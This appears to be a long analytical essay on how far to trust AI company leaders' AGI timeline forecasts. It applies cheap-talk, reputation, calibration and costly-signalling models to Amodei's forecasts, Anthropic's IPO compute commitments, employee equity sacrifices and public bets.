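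Blanes i Vidal (2003) predicts that investors react more to bad news than to good, and that the gap grows as they become more suspicious. He also found this in data on earnings forecasts. In the example, a listener who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the executive is honest raises their estimate by about two percentage points after hearing "soon", but lowers it by 30 points, to zero, after hearing "not soon".

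On this reasoning, listeners should take remarks that cut against the speaker's interests most seriously. Examples include Jensen Huang's 0% odds on AI agents building Nvidia and Demis Hassabis's comment about missing ingredients for AGI. Neither remark proves anything about when AGI will arrive, but a pure promoter would have been unlikely to make either, so a listener should discount them less than a forecast that AGI is two years away. If an executive gains by sounding cautious, for instance because he wants to calm regulators, the listener should instead discount his cautious remarks more.

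### Where AI executives don't fit these models

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows exactly how biased the speaker is, but nobody outside an AI company knows this about its chief executive. If the executive's bias is nine months, the nearest message means 2027 to 2035, and the listener's best guess is 2031. If the bias is three years, the same message means 2027 to mid-2040, and her best guess is late 2033. The correction for credulous listeners is just as sensitive to their assumed share of the audience. Someone who thinks a quarter of the audience is credulous will add three years to the date given by an executive with a nine-month bias. If the true share is a tenth, she should have added seven and a half years, so her estimate is four and a half years too early.

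The size of the bias also separates the sceptics' view from the milder one. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an executive's claims become uninformative, as the sceptics say they are, once the bias reaches a quarter of the listener's range of uncertainty. The result therefore depends on how uncertain she is to begin with. A two-year bias would make the claims uninformative to someone who was sure that AGI would arrive within an eight-year window, but not to someone whose window was 30 years.

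The second difference is that one statement reaches investors, customers, recruits and regulators at once, which can make an executive more honest. Suppose he wants investors to believe a date nine months earlier than the truth and regulators to believe one nine months later, and cares equally about both. If everyone hears the same statement and draws the same conclusion, his biases cancel out and the truth suits him best. If he could speak to each group privately, he would give investors too early a date and regulators too late a one, and neither should fully believe him. A public forecast may therefore deserve more weight than a private pitch to investors. This holds only to the extent that he wants different audiences to err in opposite directions, and for a company about to sell shares, investors may matter far more than everyone else.

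The third difference is probably the most serious. These models deal only with slant, so a listener who corrects perfectly for an executive's incentives is still left with his sincere opinion, which may be too optimistic or otherwise wrong.

The executive may also know no more about the date than the listener does. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) add an uninformed sender to the cheap-talk model to represent what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. An executive can know exactly how good his unreleased models are and still be uninformed about 2035. Suppose the listener thinks there is an even chance that he has no useful information about the date and would say "2027 to 2035" anyway. If informed executives kept using the three messages from the nine-month example, her best guess after hearing that would be early 2033.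 It would have been 2031 if she had been sure that he knew, and mid-2034 if he had said nothing.

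## The view that reputation keeps forecasters honest

The heads of AI companies make several forecasts a year, to audiences that can look up the old ones, so they have a reason to be honest that someone who made one forecast and then disappeared would not. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who doesn't know an adviser's motives and can judge him only by his past behavior. He found that advisers benefit from building a reputation for reliability, and that they sometimes benefit from using that reputation to mislead.

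Valsecchi (2018) explains in *Learning from Experts* that the adviser in this model is either a "friend" or an "enemy" of the listener, who finds out after each round whether the adviser told the truth. An enemy has a reason to tell the truth while the stakes are low, because he wants the listener to believe him when they are high.

For example, suppose an executive would gain 1 by exaggerating this year, 1 by exaggerating next year and 10 by exaggerating the year after, when he raises money. Anyone who catches him exaggerating will never believe him again. He would get only 1 in total by exaggerating now, but 10 by waiting until the third year. So he tells the truth for the first two years, and listeners are right to believe him then.

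But a listener learns nothing about his character from those two years, since an honest executive would have said the same things. If the listener gave him a 50% chance of being honest at the start, the chance should still be 50% when he asks for money.

A single lie exposes the executive in this example. Timeline claims are harder to judge because honest people also get dates wrong. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information, such as company insiders and market gurus. An opportunistic adviser can then pass off a lie as an honest mistake and manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

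### What a missed date tells the listener

Suppose honest forecasters' dated claims come true 70% of the time and opportunists' 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) An honest forecaster is then 3/7 as likely to miss as an opportunist, so a miss multiplies the odds that a forecaster is honest by 3/7. A hit multiplies them by 7/3.

| Forecaster's record | Odds that he is honest | Listener's belief that he is honest |
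|---|---|---|
| No claims yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One miss | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| Two misses | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| Three misses | 27 to 343 | 7% |
| One miss and one hit | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Her belief falls below 10% only when he has three more misses than hits. An opportunist who misses seven times in ten will make seven or eight claims, on average, before that happens. If he makes one dated claim a year, that could be most of his time as chief executive. He can last longer by lying less. If 60% of his claims came true, one miss would lower her belief only from 50% to 43%.

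A track record also counts against forecasters who are sincerely over-optimistic. The listener loses trust in a sincere forecaster whose dates prove right 30% of the time as quickly as in a liar with the same record. She can't tell which one she is dealing with, but she mostly needs to know whether to rely on the next date.

### Amodei's forecasts about code

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Ryan Greenblatt graded the 90% forecast that autumn in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He thought that forecast hadn't come true, though he called the situation "somewhat complicated".

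"90% of code" could mean all the code in the world or only the code at companies like Anthropic. Greenblatt thought AI was probably writing most of the code Anthropic's engineers committed to its shared codebase, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. So even the company with the most reason to use Claude was, by its own count, apparently still below 90% eight months after the deadline.

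The forecast missed on either reading, but a hit-or-miss score is rather harsh here because it treats a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Anthropic says that Claude's share of its code was in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who believed Amodei in March 2025 would have been much closer to the truth about Anthropic's code than someone who expected the share to stay small for years.

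A high share of AI-written code also doesn't necessarily mean a large speedup. Greenblatt noted that Anthropic's employees reported a speedup of only 20 to 40% when AI was probably writing most of their committed code.

Amodei's Davos forecast about software engineers covers more than writing code, and its deadline is January 2027. People will probably judge it wrong if they count the whole job, but may not if they count only execution. Because he hedged the forecast, its failure would be weaker evidence against him than if he had made it confidently.

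In the example above, a listener who counted both forecasts as misses would lower her trust in him from 50% to 16%. That drop would be too large, because it is calculated as if the misses were independent. Both forecasts rest on the same guess, that coding models would improve very quickly. If that guess was too optimistic, the forecasts would tend to fail together, so the second miss is weaker evidence against him once she has allowed for the first.

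She should also be careful with lists of an executive's famous predictions. People remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or surprisingly right, and whoever compiles the list usually has a view already. Suppose 12 of an executive's 20 dated claims came true. A listener who took a critic's list of five misses at face value would lower her trust from 50% to about 1%. The full record, with four more hits than misses, would instead raise it to 97%. A handful of well-known forecasts by Amodei or Musk is selected in the same way, so it can't show how often either man is right.

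### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic made a much bigger forecast in March 2025, writing in its recommendations for the US government's AI action plan that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The document it submitted reportedly said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt found the same variation in other statements by Anthropic and Amodei, some of which suggested a probability above 50% and others only a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this view.

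Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. Since it hadn't said exactly what would count as powerful AI, he worked out from Amodei's description what such systems should be able to do:

- carry out AI research and development with essentially no human help, at least as fast as it would go with human labour
- do essentially all the remote scientific research work at any one company, in most relevant fields
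- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely

He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. In November 2025, he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because METR's measure of task length would reach only about 16 hours by the end of 2026 on the existing trend, far short of what full automation would need.

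How much the result should affect Anthropic's reputation depends on what "expect" meant. Suppose a listener thinks Anthropic's view and Greenblatt's 6% are equally likely to be the right one. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Probability Anthropic meant | Belief in Anthropic's view if powerful AI arrives in time | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 10% |
| 50% | 89% | 35% |
| 25% | 81% | 44% |

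If Anthropic meant "could", it loses little if it is wrong and gains a lot if it is right. An executive who wants the benefits of a bold forecast without the risk therefore has a reason to leave out the probability. Greenblatt assumed a probability of about 50%, and he accepted that one failed forecast at those odds shouldn't change anyone's mind too much.

In December 2026 the forecast is still unresolved, although "late 2026" is nearly over. Greenblatt had also sketched the milestones he would expect if Anthropic were right. One was that by March 2026, AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take one of the company's engineers a day. He suggested estimating this by halving METR's figure, which for Claude Opus 4.6 gives very roughly six hours of in-house work, close to a working day.

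The later milestones were far more demanding. They required research engineers to be working about five times as fast by September, and AI to be doing essentially all research engineering by December. The public evidence from the second half of the year falls short of this. Anthropic employees were still directing the AI agents in August, and the doubled pace that METR estimated is far from research that runs without people. So although Greenblatt had expected less acceleration than METR estimated, he still seems likely to be right about the date.

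### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who does state a probability can be graded more fairly. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to whatever happened. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the deadline, a 50% forecast scores −0.69 and Greenblatt's 6% scores −0.06. If it does arrive, they score −0.69 and −2.81. A forecaster maximizes his expected score by stating the probability he believes.

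That guarantee covers a single forecast. An expert who makes several might mislead people at first and then earn points for correcting them. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, studied an expert who earns the logarithmic score for each improvement he makes on the public's current forecast. They found that his best strategy is to always tell the truth and to publish a new forecast whenever he learns something.

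Their result assumes that everyone already knows how good the expert is, and that his information and the public's arrive in a particular way. They also give an example with a different pattern of information, in which he should lie the first time. But the result suggests that a useful record would consist of a probability for each date, which Anthropic would publish and update as its models improved. Greenblatt had to invent the milestones for 2026 because he knew of none from Anthropic.

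With enough forecasts, a listener can also check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events he gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how much an expert who has to pass this test can still slant his forecasts in his own interest.

They give the example of a place where each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster says there is an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and a 20% chance after a dry one. Over ten days, he passes the test. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% fails, because it doesn't always rain when he says it will. But another forecaster mixes up some of the days and says 60% or 40%. It rains on three of his five 60% days and two of his five 40% days, so he passes too, even though he tells people less than he knows.

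Jain and Perchet prove that, for processes whose long-run behaviour is stable, a calibrated expert can merge his honest forecasts into vaguer ones but can't make them more extreme in the long run. A calibration test would therefore catch an executive who kept giving a 90% chance to things that happened half the time.

It wouldn't catch every lie. In another of their examples, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. The platform gains when users spend more time on it, and they do so when its forecasts are vague, so it announces 15% or 85% instead. On one in nine of the days when it knows the chance is 5%, it says 85%. This badly misleads users, but the 85% forecasts still come true 85% of the time.

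An expert can even pass a calibration test without knowing anything. Someone who says "50%" every day will be calibrated if it rains on half of all days, and Jain and Perchet cite a proof that an uninformed expert can find a way to pass whatever the weather. So a listener who wants to know whether an executive has useful information also has to check whether he gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

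AI executives are still far from risking their reputations on a calibration test, which needs many forecasts with stated probabilities. An executive may make only a few dated claims a year, mostly without probabilities. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes two independent 50% forecasts has a one in four chance of being wrong on both.

### When protecting a reputation distorts the forecast

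Caring about reputation can also make an honest person lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but thinks affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, the policymaker she advises may think she is racist and ignore her advice on everything else. She may therefore recommend affirmative action even though she thinks it is a mistake and cares only about good policy.

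In Morris's model, a good adviser wants what the listener wants, while a bad one always pushes the same way. An AI executive under suspicion of hype is in a similar position. Suppose a listener gives him a 50% chance of being honest, and his evidence on whether AGI is near is right 90% of the time. If honest executives report what they see and promoters always say "soon", her belief that he is honest changes like this once she learns the truth:

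| What he said | What happened | Belief that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Soon" | AGI was near | 47% |
| "Soon" | AGI was far off | 9% |
| "Not soon" | either | 100% |

An executive who says "soon" looks slightly less honest afterwards, even if he turns out to be right, because a promoter would have said the same thing. One who says "not soon" looks honest even if he was wrong. An honest executive with evidence that AGI is near will therefore say that it isn't, if he cares enough about being believed next time. Once listeners realise this, they stop believing "not soon" as well. Morris shows that when the good adviser cares enough about her reputation, nobody's statements carry any information.

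Reputation can still benefit listeners overall. Morris points out that it also restrains bad advisers and helps listeners identify them. Which effect is largest depends on the parameter values.

An executive may instead want people to think he is well informed, whether or not they think he is honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) found in *Reputational cheap talk* that this motive usually rules out complete honesty too. In their main examples, experts shift their reports towards what listeners already expect, because an extreme forecast would make them look badly informed.

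For example, suppose everyone, including the executive, initially thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI is far off. He then sees evidence that it is near, and this kind of evidence is right 70% of the time. His estimate of the chance that AGI is near rises from 20% to 37%. He still thinks "far off" is more likely to prove correct, so he says that, and the public never learns of the evidence. In this version of the model, he would report honestly only if the initial estimate were between 30% and 70%.

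Different audiences expect different dates. Most of the public may expect AGI to be decades away, but an executive who mainly wants to impress AI researchers and investors could be shading his forecast towards the dates they expect, which may be much earlier. Forecasters can also have a reason to move away from the consensus. Valsecchi describes a contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Entrants exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus, since fewer people will share the prize if an unusual forecast comes true. She also describes a model by Prendergast and Stole in which people overreact to new information early on, to seem talented, and later refuse to change their minds because that would suggest they had been wrong before. An executive who sticks to an old date may be doing this, or he may still believe the date.

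### Choosing between two forecasters

Competition doesn't necessarily make forecasters more honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts who care how they compare with their rivals behave just as they would alone, provided that each has independent information. But *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows that competing experts can be honest if the listener has to choose one of them.

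In the model, one speaker is an expert who knows the truth and the other is a quack who knows nothing. Each speaker's only goal is for the listener to choose him. She can't tell which is which, but she has some rough evidence of her own. If that evidence rules out what one speaker says, she picks the other.

When her evidence fits both claims, Hörner and Onuchic have her lean towards whichever speaker made the more extreme one. If she tossed a coin instead, the quack would stick to moderate claims, since her evidence is less likely to rule these out, and the expert would be tempted to do the same. Favouring the more extreme claim removes the quack's reason to stay moderate. It doesn't tempt the expert to exaggerate, because moving away from the truth makes it more likely that her evidence will rule him out.

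Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2042, and the listener's own evidence, which is never off by more than three years and nine months, points to 2032. One forecaster says 2029 and the other says 2033. Both dates fit her evidence, but 2029 is further from the middle of the 2027–2042 range. Under one version of Hörner and Onuchic's rule, she chooses the 2029 forecaster about 73% of the time. Across all the cases she might face, she would pick the real expert 79% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other arrangement could do better.

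A listener who always prefers the forecaster closest to the consensus rewards forecasters for playing safe. This doesn't mean that AI executives who predict early dates deserve extra trust. Hörner and Onuchic assume that neither speaker cares which date the listener believes, as long as she chooses him. An executive who is selling shares also cares which date she believes.

### When reputation stops working

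An executive who exaggerates may never face a penalty for it. Suppose he gains 10 by predicting an early date when he raises money, and would lose 30 if listeners later held the miss against him. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that he is still in the job when the date arrives, a 60% chance that people agree on whether the forecast failed, and a 50% chance that they still care. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance that he loses the 30. His expected loss is therefore 7.2, which is less than the 10 he gains, so he exaggerates.

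Distant dates make all three chances smaller. A forecast for 2035 can't embarrass the forecaster for years, and he may have retired by then. Amodei has risked more by naming dates one or two years away. This counts a little in his favour, since a promoter who cared about his reputation would probably have been vaguer.

When the definition of a forecast's key term can shift, people are less likely to agree that the forecast was wrong. If Anthropic has a system in July 2027 that does most AI research but little other office work, the company could say that powerful AI has arrived, and Greenblatt's first test might support that claim. Someone who reads "exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields" literally would disagree. Greenblatt tried to prevent this by publishing his interpretation in advance and asking to be corrected if he had it wrong.

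A company can also raise money before its forecast comes due. Anthropic's initial public offering came two months before the deadline for the software-engineer forecast and about eight months before Greenblatt's test. Investors who bought because of either forecast can't take their money back if that forecast fails, but they can refuse to buy next time. Reputation therefore still restrains a company that expects to need more money, for instance to pay for more computing power.

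Reputation restrains a company much less if the company doesn't expect to need anyone's trust later. In the last period of Morris's model, a bad adviser has no reputation left to protect and always pushes his preferred answer. An executive who believes that powerful AI will arrive in two years and make whoever builds it extremely rich may think of the next funding round as his last. If he is right, he won't need investors to believe his later forecasts, and if he is wrong, he will still have had the money to try to build it.

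## The view that spending and sacrifice reveal what executives believe

Some people ignore what AI executives say about timelines and watch what they buy. An executive who thinks powerful AI is two years away may not care what investors will think of his forecasts in 2030, but he should want a great deal of computing power before that AI arrives. These observers are looking for a costly signal, an act that is worthwhile only for someone who holds a particular belief.

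Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) set out the condition for such a signal. In his example, able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs an able worker 1/2 and a less able worker 1, and makes neither more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching 1.5 units then raises a worker's wage by 1, but costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able worker 1.5. Only able workers therefore get the education, and employers can correctly infer ability from it.

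If education were equally hard for both workers, either both would study or neither would, and the diploma wouldn't distinguish them. So a large expense isn't necessarily a signal. If an AI company spent a billion dollars advertising its timeline, this would be weak evidence that it believed the date, because the advertisements would attract investors either way.

Public sacrifices can also make credible claims more precise. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks (2000), extends Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the sender publicly destroy some of his own money as well as speak. With words alone, the most exact claim the executive with a nine-month bias could credibly make about near dates was "2027 to 2035". In one equilibrium with burned money, he can credibly say "2027 to 2030" if he burns enough to hurt him as much as leaving the listener about four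 years from the belief he wants. If he burns nothing in that equilibrium, he can say only "2030 to 2037" or something later.

If the executive knows that AGI will come in 2028, burning the money is worth it to him, because otherwise the observer will guess mid-2033. If he knows that it will come in 2031, he still wants her to guess earlier than mid-2033, but not enough to burn that much. Her typical error falls from 1.9 years to about 1.6, but the money he burns leaves him worse off on average than words alone would. Buying computers is a less wasteful signal because he gets the computers.

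### Why Anthropic didn't buy more compute

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic's spending didn't match his forecasts. Amodei had said he was 90% sure that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI, would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take only one to three. Patel argued that AI able to do everything a Nobel Prize winner can do would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected it that soon should want the biggest data centre they could get. He thought Anthropic's caution suited a company with "more moderate timelines".

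Amodei replied that he was more confident about the technology than about the revenue. Once genius-level AI existed, customers might take a year or two to start spending trillions on it, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order them before it knows what it will earn.

He said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If it kept that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if he did and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion with fivefold annual growth, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

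Patel wasn't convinced that slow customers mattered so much. He said that if JPMorgan didn't want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain", but said a company whose forecast was off by only a year might be bankrupt before it could benefit. He said the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, and that ordering that much would bankrupt Anthropic if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead.

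Patel's best argument was that even at the slow end of Amodei's own range, with the geniuses taking three years to arrive, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei answered that the industry was heading that way. He said it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, which might mean 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $3 to $4.5 trillion a year. Patel pointed out that this was for the whole industry, and guessed that Anthropic would be spending about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Amodei said the numbers were too small but wouldn't give his own.

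Amodei had a good reason not to order a trillion dollars a year of compute, but that reason also makes Anthropic's spending a poor guide to his timeline. He buys compute according to when he expects revenue, which he thinks could come years after the technology. Patel complained that someone who thought AI was ten years from generating trillions of dollars could have the same outlook. Amodei disagreed, but his reply was another timeline claim, that he found it hard to imagine there wouldn't be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

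### The belief a purchase implies

A simple calculation shows what an outsider can infer from a purchase. Suppose a company gains G if it buys extra compute and the revenue arrives in time, and loses L if the revenue is late. If p is the probability that it arrives in time, buying is worth pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when:

p > L / (L + G)

| Loss if the revenue is late | Buying implies a belief above |
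|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| Three times the gain | 75% |
| Nine times the gain | 90% |

Bankruptcy is far worse than missing some sales, so L is probably much larger than G. If L is three times G, an executive who is 60% sure that the revenue will arrive in time shouldn't buy. An observer can infer from his restraint that he is less than 75% sure, but not that he privately thinks AGI is far away.

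Also, p is the probability of the revenue, which requires both the technology and the customers. If Amodei thought the geniuses had a 60% chance of arriving in time and customers had a 50% chance of adopting them fast enough, p would be 30%. For p to reach 75%, he would have to be about 87% sure of each.

The same rule covers how much to buy. A company needs its last billion dollars of compute only if demand is high enough, so it should stop buying when the chance of that falls to L/(L + G). In December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it does this, it is about 90% sure of needing everything it orders. Its orders then reflect how bad Amodei thinks a bad year could be, not what he expects in a typical year. An executive who expects the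 geniuses in 2028 and one who expects them in 2036 would order the same amount if they agreed about the low-growth scenario.

### About $900 billion of commitments

In October, eight months after the interview, outsiders learned much more about what Anthropic was buying. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, described its largest compute deals. The filing left the total blank, so commentators added up the deals themselves.

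Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* put Anthropic's compute commitments at $782 to $807 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) put them at roughly $800 billion. Fortune published two different totals on the same day. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* gave up to $750 billion, while Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* gave the much lower figure in its title. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, the lower figure consists of $417 billion in agreements plus $125 to $150 billion for reserved capacity.

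Anthropic's own figure was higher than all of these. An amendment filed on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the $895.4 billion excludes another $150 to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment. Tom's Hardware included an estimate for capacity of this kind. Without it, the deals on its list come to about $657 billion, so roughly $240 billion of Anthropic's total comes from larger commitments, later deals or deals that the October filing didn't describe.

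The exit terms of Anthropic's cloud deals tell us more about what it believes than the total does. Tom's Hardware lists the terms for each deal, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the November figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | after five years | only on default |
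| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | mid-2033 | if Microsoft breaches the contract or doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | if Nscale breaches the contract or misses its targets |
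| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | 2034 | if Lambda breaches the contract, misses its milestones or can't secure a site |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computers, so those deals would be very expensive for a company that didn't expect to need them. The SpaceXAI deal is a much weaker signal. It costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so if Anthropic changed its mind in March 2027, it could probably leave after paying roughly $20 billion.

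The length of the contracts is weak evidence about timelines, because a company would have a use for computers in 2033 whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2036. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The spending before the end of 2030 is better evidence, and it averages about $106 billion a year. This is close to the $100 billion that Patel guessed and Amodei called too small, though the payments will grow over time and Anthropic may well sign more deals.

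### Other reasons to buy

Ordinary growth could pay for these commitments without a country of geniuses. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $68 billion. If growth slowed from 47% in that quarter alone to 40% a year, revenue would still reach an annual rate of about $187 billion by the third quarter of 2029 and $261 billion a year later. That would cover an average compute bill of $106 billion a year, with a lot left over for other costs.

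This growth isn't guaranteed. Kahn notes that about 80% of first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic says in the filing that it expects its growth rate to decline. So the commitments show considerable confidence that people will keep paying for Claude, but someone who expected AGI in 2036 could be just as confident of that.

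Anthropic also seems to have been short of compute for the customers it already had. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than compute ordered years ahead. Amodei had told Patel that he accepted some risk of having too little compute. If Anthropic did run short, his earlier orders were too cautious even for ordinary demand.

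Research spending is harder to explain by existing demand. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year went on training, research and internal use. This spending pays off only if better models bring in more money. But Anthropic would need better models to keep its customers even if it thought AGI was distant, because its rivals are improving theirs.

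Competition can lower the probability of success a company needs to justify buying compute. Suppose that if the revenue arrives and Anthropic hasn't bought enough compute, it misses the gain G and also loses D because customers move permanently to a competitor. Buying now makes sense when p is above L/(L + G + D). With L three times G and D twice G, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. Amodei has described this danger himself, and Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own development. If D is large enough, a company in a race may buy a great deal of compute even if it thinks it will probably regret the purchase.

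It also matters whose money is at risk. On top of the $81.3 billion from the public offering, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC put in $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Several of these companies supply Anthropic, so they will get some of their money back as orders. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes but own only about 10% of the company, so they decide how much compute to buy, mostly with other people's money.

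Anthropic's founders still have a lot to lose, since their remaining stake was worth about $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. They sold just over 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, that is about $1.9 billion, or just over 1% of what they owned. Such a small sale is not good evidence that they have lost faith. But keeping the rest is also weak evidence of when they expect AGI, since restrictions on selling cover them for up to a year and the shares could do well without AGI.

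Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a purchase would gain $100 billion if demand arrived and lose $300 billion if it didn't, but the company's shares are worth only $100 billion. Suppliers and lenders would bear the other $200 billion of the loss, so shareholders would break even on average at a 50% chance of demand arriving, rather than 75%. Anthropic isn't in this position now. It was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, and at the end of September, before the offering, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $70.7 billion due over the following year.

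The commitments are therefore weak evidence about Amodei's timeline. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that he sincerely expects the geniuses by 2029. Suppose also that Anthropic would be 90% likely to sign deals on this scale if he does, and still 80% likely if he doesn't, because of demand and rivals. Seeing the deals should then raise the observer's belief in his sincerity from 50% to only 53%.

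She would have learned much more from an order for a trillion dollars a year. If a sincere Amodei had a 20% chance of placing one and an insincere Amodei a 1% chance, the order would have raised her belief to 95%. But its absence should lower her belief only to about 45%, since even a sincere Amodei probably wouldn't have placed it. So Patel was right that the restraint is evidence against short timelines, but it isn't strong evidence.

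Either way, an order can show only that Amodei is sincere, not that he is right.

### Giving up equity

Employees sometimes make sacrifices that are smaller in dollars but much larger relative to their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected AGI within a few years, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. By refusing, he risked losing equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested equity, but he didn't know that when he refused.

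Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his OpenAI shares is impressive, but it is a poor signal of when he expects AGI. Someone who thinks OpenAI will soon build AGI and become very rich should value its shares more than someone who thinks AGI is far off. Giving them up would therefore cost the believer more, whereas Spence's condition requires that it cost him less. It would cost him less only if he thought money would soon be useless, because AI would either kill everyone or make everyone rich. An observer who doesn't know which of these views Kokotajlo held can't infer a date from what he did.

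His refusal does show that he cared a great deal about being free to warn people, so he presumably took the risk from AI seriously. It also gives a listener less reason to suspect that he shades his forecasts to raise OpenAI's share price.

NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had left before his equity vested, and he warned that AI could kill all humans. Someone who gives this a 10% chance might refuse to work on AI whether he expects the danger in 2028 or in 2045. The timing of his exit may reveal a little more about when he expects it, since a person who thought the danger was decades away could have waited for his shares to vest before leaving. But he may just have felt that staying was wrong.

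### Betting on a date

People can also bet directly on a date. Someone who accepts an even-odds bet that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, and who cares only about the money, must think the chance is above 50%. At other odds, the threshold is again L/(L + G), where L is the amount he would lose and G is the amount he would win.

Actual bets on AI reveal less than this. Marcus's offers to bet Musk a million dollars don't test Musk's beliefs very well, because that is very little money to him. If he ignored them, he may have doubted his own forecast or just not wanted to give a critic publicity.

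In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky got his money first because he couldn't collect it later if he was right. The bet is about extinction, so it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive if AGI turns out to be safe. It is weak evidence even about extinction, because doubling $100 over 13 years amounts to paying about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. Someone who could earn that much by investing the $100 would break even on the bet while thinking extinction was impossible.

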